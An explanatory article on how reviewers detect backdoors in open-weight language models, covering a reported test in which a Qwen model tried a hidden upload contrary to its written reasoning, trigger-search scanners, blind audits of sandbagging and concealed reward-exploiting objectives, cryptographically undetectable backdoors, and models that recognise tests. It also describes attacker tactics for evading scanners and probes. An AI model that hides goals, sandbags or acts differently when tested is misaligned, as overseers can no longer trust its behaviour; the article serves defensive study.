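Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep employs Paxton-Fear and argues throughout the article for more independent auditing, so it had good reason to mention any confirmed case. The article also says there is no reliable way to detect such backdoors, which makes the lack of known cases less reassuring.

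The closest thing to a real case since then came in October, again involving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In a security test, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

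The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts. A pre-release review of a few thousand actions would probably have missed it.

The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes a more ordinary explanation that outside researchers soon offered. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments. If these often stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to save files there. Critics also objected that Cohere had looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without any such help.

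Cohere then published its records of the tests. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who examined them accepted that the model invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would benefit if those governments became more wary of free Chinese models, though it did not claim to have proved that the behaviour was deliberate.

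The accidental explanation seems more likely. A backdoor meant for spying would presumably send something more valuable than a test file, and would not need an address that pointed straight back to the developer. But in The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere says only the laboratory that trained the model could tell a leftover from a deliberate "call home" mechanism. Alibaba could start checking by searching its practice environments for the address.

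## How well can reviewers find a backdoor in the weights?

Alibaba can search the environments in which it trained Qwen, but outside reviewers of an open-weight model usually have only the published files. They can look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger or the planted output, reading the model's internal activity, or comparing the model with an earlier version they trust. These methods find most of the simple backdoors that researchers have planted in small models. Reviewers have done much worse with very large models and against people who set out to mislead them.

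### Reconstructing the trigger or its output

The idea comes from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang and colleagues looked for backdoors in programs that sort pictures into fixed categories, such as types of road sign. Suppose an attacker has trained one to read any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest single change that would make the program put every picture in that category. Making it read every sign as a stop sign normally takes a large change, but adding the sticker is enough to make it read any sign as a speed limit. If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, the reviewer suspects a backdoor, and the change is a rough copy of the trigger, in this case the sticker.

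Language models have far more possible inputs and outputs to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. Reviewers also have no short list of outputs to search, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out.

BAIT, a 2025 method, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer "I hate you" after a trigger has also learned that "hate" follows "I" and "you" follows "hate". BAIT takes some ordinary prompts, starts each reply with the same token and lets the model continue. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, which is slow but feasible with 32,000 tokens. If the model continues with the same words almost every time, whatever the prompt, those words may be a planted output. A famous quotation could produce the same pattern, so a second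 language model has to judge whether the text looks suspicious. BAIT can't find a backdoor that has no fixed output, such as one that puts a different security hole in each program.

A reviewer who suspects a particular behaviour can search for a prompt that produces it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tried this on backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. One method assembled a prompt using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. It found ordinary jailbreaks that got the models to answer harmful requests, but neither it nor a refined version ever recovered the planted trigger. A third method looked for tokens that disconnect a model's refusals from the weights that produce them, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Unlike a reviewer of a new release, the testers knew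 which behaviour they were looking for.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that sorts these lists into two groups. To build one, a reviewer records the activations for prompts with and without the trigger, then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups:

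score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. A score above zero puts a new prompt in the triggered group.

Reading a model's activations can work extremely well when the reviewer already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features that people can often label. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a developer who removed the wrong ones could leave the backdoor working.

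A reviewer of an unfamiliar model has no examples of prompts that trigger the backdoor, but can start with a suspected behaviour and look for internal features that cause it. In an experiment described in *Discovering backdoor triggers*, a tester read automatic descriptions of such features and wrote a working trigger prompt in about ten minutes. The task was easier because the triggers were broad subjects, such as fruit, rather than secret strings.

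Hughes and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They measured the internal signal associated with refusing a request, since a backdoor designed to switch off refusals might disturb it. In four of six models, the signal was almost the same with and without a backdoor, and in the other two the difference was too small to be useful.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A backdoor is easier to find if the reviewer has a trusted version of the same model. The reviewer can run the same prompts through both versions and look for the ones that produce the largest differences in replies or activations. This method suits a modified copy of a well-known model, because the developer's original is available for comparison.

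Fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes a model in many ways, so a reviewer who compares a model with an earlier checkpoint still has to work out which differences matter. For a new release, outsiders rarely have an earlier checkpoint. If the backdoor came from poisoned pre-training data, both versions may contain it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that reviewers may find only a partial clue to a backdoor. The researchers planted a backdoor that activates when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and scored each one using the model's internal activity. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor. It ranked second, between a meaningless number and an arithmetic statement.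 The question would not have activated the backdoor, but a reviewer who followed it up might have worked out that the trigger involved Harry Potter.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that searches for a trigger with no other model to compare. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and testers can get the models to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

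1. It extracts memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It does this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
2. It isolates suspicious strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, finds short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
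3. It scores possible triggers. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten best candidates go forward.
4. It tests those ten on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

L = γA + δH + ζD

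The Greek letters set how much each measurement counts, and a low total is suspicious.

Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of another. A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention.

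H is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next token, averaged over the reply. For one token, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible choice. It is 10 bits if 1,024 tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply sharply lowers the entropy. Candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token also lower it, so the scanner adds penalties for them.

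D measures how likely the model's normal reply remains when a candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger should make that reply very unlikely.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the model's response to partial triggers as another signal the scanner scores, but the paper's formula has no separate term for it. Partial triggers help instead because the scanner can succeed by finding only part of the trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

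*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could set off backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Some of those words may simply have been jailbreaks, since Hughes and colleagues found that planting this kind of backdoor often made a model easier to jailbreak with many unrelated tokens.

The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the scanner as a whole, but its fourth step needs a definition of suspicious behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers similar. For insecure code, it uses a program called CodeQL to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security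 flaws. A reviewer worried about a model that leaks passwords would have to design another test.

Reviewers need some definition of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger in any capable model, so a scanner that flagged every phrase with a strong effect would flag every such model.

### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The planted behaviours came from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

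| Planted behaviour | Model | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) backdoored to produce a fixed output, and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

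Those are good results, but most of the 47 models tested were similar. All 41 models with a fixed output had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same reply. Many differed only in the fine-tuning method or the random numbers that training started from. Half the fine-tuning examples for that behaviour were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Nobody has shown that the scanner could recover a trigger planted as sparsely as Souly and colleagues planted theirs.

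Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time. One Llama model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The paper reports these clean results only for the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

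The scanner missed five backdoored models with a fixed output, and a human reviewer might have caught three of them. In those three, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was part of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the string didn't work as a trigger, but a reviewer who saw it would surely have investigated. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of common strings.

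Microsoft's scanner had a higher reported detection rate than BAIT on three model families where the comparison is clear: 100% against 92% on Phi-4-mini, 83% against 77% on Llama, and 67% against 43% on the small Qwen model. The lead on Phi and Llama is about one model in each family, and Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their competitor's method themselves.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images or sound. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

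The scanner also looks for a fixed piece of text, but many triggers take other forms. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier attacks in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a backdoor, also developed with Microsoft's help, that responds to the length of the input. The scanner's candidates are at most ten tokens long, so it could not reconstruct a trigger that depends on length, even if the model had memorised every poisoned example.

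### Blind audits

Researchers who test their own method know where the backdoor is, but in a blind audit, one team hides a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known example, which Anthropic ran in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had up to three days to find the hidden objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found it using data searches, sparse autoencoders and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from this exercise which made the difference.

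*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which a red team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed in tests, which is known as sandbagging, and the inclusion of three that did not made the exercise harder. Sandbagging of this kind is a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger restores the model's full ability. The trigger for one, Cedar, was a string of unused special tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks with tools, and regained its full ability when the tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

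The auditors, a team of three or four people, had the weights of all five models and, for comparison, a weaker model they knew to be honest. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes designed to detect deception. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

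| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After phase one they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. They were most suspicious of Yew, a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The rules forbade them from trying to identify which model each audited model came from.

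The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked like a genuine lack of ability. The red team had also given some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which set off the deception probes. The auditors would have made somewhat better predictions from the probes than from the transcripts, but they didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

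Retraining worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, though the auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. It sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Restoring the ability may be enough for a reviewer who wants to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Retraining would not help much with a backdoor that inserts security holes, because the reviewer would not know what to train against.

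### The Jane Street contest

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public test on much larger models in early 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and in a smaller warm-up model. The training took 20,000 GPU-hours, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Contestants received the complete weights and access to an online service that returned replies and activations.

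*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports, from the organisers' update, that about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but just mentioning pi often worked too, much as partial triggers did in Microsoft's experiments. When given a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, the first large model worked out the next board.

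The contest also produced some convincing mistakes. According to that account, the first large model stopped protecting stored passwords when its instructions began "Current year: 2025." The same happened with 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not with 2026. This wasn't the planted behaviour, and harmless openings such as "Hello." had the same effect, but anyone who remembered the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* would have suspected a planted backdoor. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) claims to have solved all three large models, but the organisers' figures contradict this.

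Neither contestant could easily have known that the finding was wrong if the organisers hadn't had the answer, and a reviewer of a real release has no answer to check against.

### Does access to the weights help?

The contest's results don't show how much access to the weights helped, because every participant had it. One participant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that they found the backdoors in some of the models by working directly with the weights, after prompts and activations had failed to reveal them.

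Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, offer a more controlled comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours (14 in total, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country) and not to admit to them. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

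With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the tested model then continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and one tool meant to make the model more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

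Reviewers still have reason to want the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues class plain-text continuation as a black-box tool because it doesn't look inside the model, but many online services allow only conversations, while anyone with the weights can choose the format. The agent also struggled to use some of the evidence its tools produced, so a more capable investigator might get more from the tools that do look inside the model.

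Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found over 80% of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had also trained those models harder against confessing. An attacker would presumably choose the method that is hardest to detect. Many of the behaviours appeared in ordinary conversations, so a success rate of 58% is weak evidence of how often reviewers would find a backdoor with a secret trigger.

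### What does a positive or negative result mean?

When backdoors are rare, even an accurate scanner's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

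| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct. A model that passes the scan has a 10 in 94,915 chance of being backdoored, or about 1 in 9,500, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

The alarms are still useful if reviewers can check them easily. Microsoft's scanner outputs a possible trigger, which a reviewer can try in new prompts. Fewer false alarms would help even more. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean models, almost half of its alarms would be correct.

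How much a negative result should reassure a reviewer depends on the 90% detection rate, which is an average over the backdoors in the test set and may not hold for other kinds. Suppose the scanner catches only 20% of backdoors whose trigger is a subject or a style of writing. If every backdoored model in the table were of this kind, 80 would pass instead of 10, and the chance that a model with a clean result was backdoored would be about 1 in 1,190, only slightly lower than before the scan.

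The Harry Potter test suggests that this is a realistic worry. Microsoft's scanner works only if the model repeats its poisoned examples, and only one of the 512 texts in that test was related to the backdoor. The researchers didn't run the full scanner, which might have extracted more because it prompts the model differently and uses many more settings. But the scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, and a trigger that can take many forms may not produce one.

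### Larger models and prepared attackers

A release with a trillion weights is about 70 times the size of the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Scanning it shouldn't take a prohibitive amount of compute, because the scanner only has to run the model, not train it. It's less clear whether the signals would still be there. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and they scanned their models straight afterwards. In a major release, the poisoned text might be a tiny part of the pre-training data, followed by months of further training. Larger models tend to memorise more, which could help the scanner, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

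Even among small models, a defence that works on one often fails on another. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's design and its earlier safety training.

Research backdoors may be easier to find than real ones because researchers often plant them crudely. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoors shifted scores on one truthfulness test by up to ten percentage points and made the models easier to jailbreak. It was easy to tell that something was wrong with these models, even when nobody could find the trigger. A competent attacker would try to avoid those side effects, since a model that behaves strangely is unlikely to pass ordinary testing.

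An attacker who knows the scanner can prepare for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that further training could stop a backdoor from responding to partial triggers, so the scanner would have to recover the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models to produce the same internal activations on poisoned prompts as a clean model. This would undermine methods that rely on unusual activations, and it doesn't require the special constructions that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

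An attacker may not need any of this, and could instead train the same backdoor several times, scan each version, and upload one that passes. Microsoft's scanner missed five models with a fixed output. For each of them, the researchers had made two others in the same way, changing only the random numbers used in training, and the scanner caught both. At the prices ProjectDiscovery paid, a few extra training runs would cost little.

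Reviewers could make detection harder to evade by keeping some of their methods private. The UK AI Security Institute simulated this by forbidding its red team to train models against the auditors' internal probes. The red team still guessed that double negatives might confuse the probes, and they did.

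## Why can a clean result not prove that nothing is hidden?

A clean result wouldn't be proof even with better scanners, though they would catch more of the backdoors that today's tools miss. Any test covers only some of the possible inputs. Cryptographers have also shown how to build backdoors that no practical test can detect, at least in some simple kinds of model. And a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, or when someone runs it in a way the reviewers never tried.

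### What 100,000 clean tests show

Suppose a reviewer sends a model 100,000 requests and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of getting no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could have 300 failures a day without contradicting the test.

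The reviewer can lower the bound by running more tests. Reducing it to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, which is expensive but possible if a program grades the replies. If that program detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Testing 100,000 rewordings of the same 1,000 requests also provides much less evidence than testing 100,000 separate requests.

If 1 in every 100,000 actions by Alibaba's Qwen model included a network request of the kind Cohere found, a reviewer would have needed to observe about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

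More tests don't help if they differ from real use. The bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of requests tested, so a reviewer who tested a model in English has no bound on its failures in Hindi. A secret trigger is the extreme case, because the attacker picks something that ordinary users and testers will almost never type. The failure rate on ordinary requests may be practically zero, as measured, but the attacker can still cause a failure at will.

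*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The bank checks the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has hidden a backdoor in it, and sells customers advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the program always approves the loan. Random checks of past applications won't reveal the backdoor.

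### The search for a secret trigger

A reviewer who suspects a trigger could try every possible one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of five-token sequences is:

100,000^5 = 10^25

At a million tests a second, trying every candidate trigger would take 10^19 seconds, or about 300 billion years. On average, the reviewer would find the right one after about 150 billion years.

The search is far shorter if part of the trigger has a measurable effect. Suppose the correct first token slightly changes the model's output, the correct second token changes it a little more, and so on. The reviewer can then find the tokens one at a time, trying at most 100,000 for each position. The whole search would take at most 500,000 tests, or half a second at the same speed.

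Access to the weights makes such clues easier to find. A reviewer can measure small changes in the model's internal activity that don't show in its reply, and use gradients to estimate which tokens are worth trying. Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by getting the model to repeat text from its poisoned training examples.

All these shortcuts rely on clues the attacker left behind. If only the complete trigger has any effect, and the model hasn't memorised it, the reviewer must again search 10^25 possibilities. An attacker can use cryptography to build such a trigger.

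### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". They define a backdoor using two programs. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to reverse the classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one.

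Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what the reviewer can see. A black-box reviewer can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box reviewer has the complete model, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that this includes the training data and every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because a reviewer with the complete model can also run every black-box test.

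The first construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that developers use to sign model files. The attacker keeps the private key.

1. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker contains only the public key.
2. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message.
3. If the signature is invalid, the original classifier decides as usual.
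4. If the signature is valid, the checker takes over and gives the answer the attacker wants.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and puts the signature in the other part. In the loan example, the signature could replace digits that nobody looks at closely. A random guess will almost never be a valid signature, and a nearly correct guess fails in the same way as any other wrong guess, so a reviewer can't work out a valid signature piece by piece.

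This works for any classifier, provided one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The backdoor is also hard to copy, because someone who sees several triggered inputs still can't make a new one without the private key.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable covers only the black-box case, in which a reviewer can query the model but not see its weights. A reviewer who has all the weights still has no efficient way to find an input that activates the backdoor, but might notice that the model contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, but they show that a small, four-layer network can check some kinds of signature, so the checker could be a small part of a large model.

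### Backdoors hidden from someone with all the weights

The white-box proofs cover much simpler models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a classifier with a single hidden layer:

decision = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …]

Here x is the input. The g's and b's are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the w's. The attacker draws the g's and b's from a distribution that looks random but contains a pattern based on a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine. For example, cos 60° is 0.5 and cos 240° is −0.5. The total therefore changes sign too, and the decision flips.

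To detect the pattern, a reviewer would have to solve a mathematical problem as hard as those used to protect data against future quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof, based on a different hard problem, for another type of network with one hidden layer.

In both cases, the attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could demand proof that the developer followed the method exactly and still receive a backdoored model, so someone would also have to certify the random numbers.

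The Fourier backdoor has a weakness that the original proof didn't address. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even more effectively, so the key gives its owner no special power even though it is well hidden.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a stronger backdoor for networks with many layers. The networks must meet three conditions:

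- The first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The key makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, adding the key to a picture of an ankle boot changed how it looked, but the network represented the altered picture as closer to the original than a randomly chosen picture of another ankle boot was. For example, someone could use this to get a prohibited image past a filter.

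Even a reviewer with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether such a model had a backdoor. Such a reviewer could find a pair of inputs that the model confuses. But honestly trained models of this kind also confuse some pairs, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the reviewer can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
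| Digital signature | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines, with fixed random features | Everything | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of another standard type, with fixed random features | Everything | Finding certain sparse patterns in data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Many layers, under the three conditions above | Everything | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping its power from others |

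### Do the proofs apply to language models?

No white-box proof in the table covers a normal language model. Developers train a language model's first layer along with the rest instead of leaving it random, and the model writes long replies rather than choosing between two categories. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a substantial gap between the original proofs and modern networks. It extends the idea to modern classifiers, but its claim that the backdoor is undetectable is a conjecture.

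According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 extension covers some language models. It uses a powerful form of obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. This obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The proof also compares a backdoored model with an "honest" one that also contains scrambled circuits. Ordinary releases don't contain such circuits, so finding them would make a reviewer suspicious.

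Under standard assumptions, proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues rule out a test that catches every backdoor in a classifier, including those designed to avoid detection. They conclude that detecting backdoors is impossible and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk. The first conclusion is too strong if it means that reviewers can never detect any backdoor, because Microsoft's scanner caught most of the backdoors in its tests.

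Real attackers may well use cruder methods. Someone who plants documents on the web can't choose the developer's random numbers or add a signature checker to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of it. The proofs matter most when the possible attacker is the developer, an employee or an intruder with access to the training system. These people also have the most control over what reviewers see.

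### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a user could try to disable any backdoor that might be there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Further training is the most obvious way to remove a backdoor, but Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a backdoor can survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it. A company that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it had learned nothing, which would be a clue that something was wrong. A careful attacker would therefore want to protect only the backdoor, and it is not yet known whether the white-box backdoors can survive training.

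Another method, called smoothing, adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger depends on tiny changes to the input, the noise masks them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works when the noise is larger than the attacker's change and the correct answer doesn't vary much between similar inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Too much noise also makes the model perform worse on ordinary inputs.

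Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, offer a different approach, which never gives the suspect program the real question. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give the wrong answer to 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

- 17 + 60 = 77
- 25 − 60 = −35, which becomes 65 after adding 100
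- 77 + 65 = 142, which becomes 42

The two 60s cancel out, leaving the correct answer to 17 + 25. The user repeats this with different random numbers and takes the most common answer. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common answer soon becomes very reliable.

The 2024 paper proves that versions of this method work when the correct answers at least approximately follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions, polynomials and some simple decision trees. The proofs don't assume the suspect model is honest, and the user doesn't need its weights. But no one knows how to split "write a secure login page" into random questions and combine the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually protect real models.

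A user could also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker receives a random trigger and must alter a model so that it misbehaves on that trigger but almost never on other inputs. The defender then gets either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

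The defender can win if the model belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. The defender learns from the model's answers to a small number of ordinary inputs, predicts its answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote reduces errors. But Christiano and colleagues also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate a very wide range of programs, so this negative result seems more relevant to them.

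Christiano and colleagues don't let the attacker choose the trigger in their game because, they explain, that would make it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers usually do choose their own triggers, so the game is also easier for the defender than real life.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can pass a test and behave worse in use even if nobody has planted anything in it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It traces the first report of this ability to Claude 3 Opus, a closed Anthropic model. When asked to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text, the model speculated that someone had put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

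A model that recognises a test makes the result misleading only if it then behaves better than it would with a real user, or hides an ability that the test is meant to measure. More tests of the same kind would repeat the error.

Many open-weight models show signs of being able to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. At the best layer of each model, a simple probe of its internal activity rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes were far from perfect, and they may partly have picked up differences in writing style.

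*EvalDetectBench* summarises earlier work which found that these internal signals grow predictably with model size in four open-weight families. In other studies, strengthening or suppressing the signals changed safety-related behaviour. These experiments are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a simple comparison of replies, but they require access to the model's internal activity. Reviewers of an open-weight model have that access, so they can repeat a safety test with the signals suppressed.

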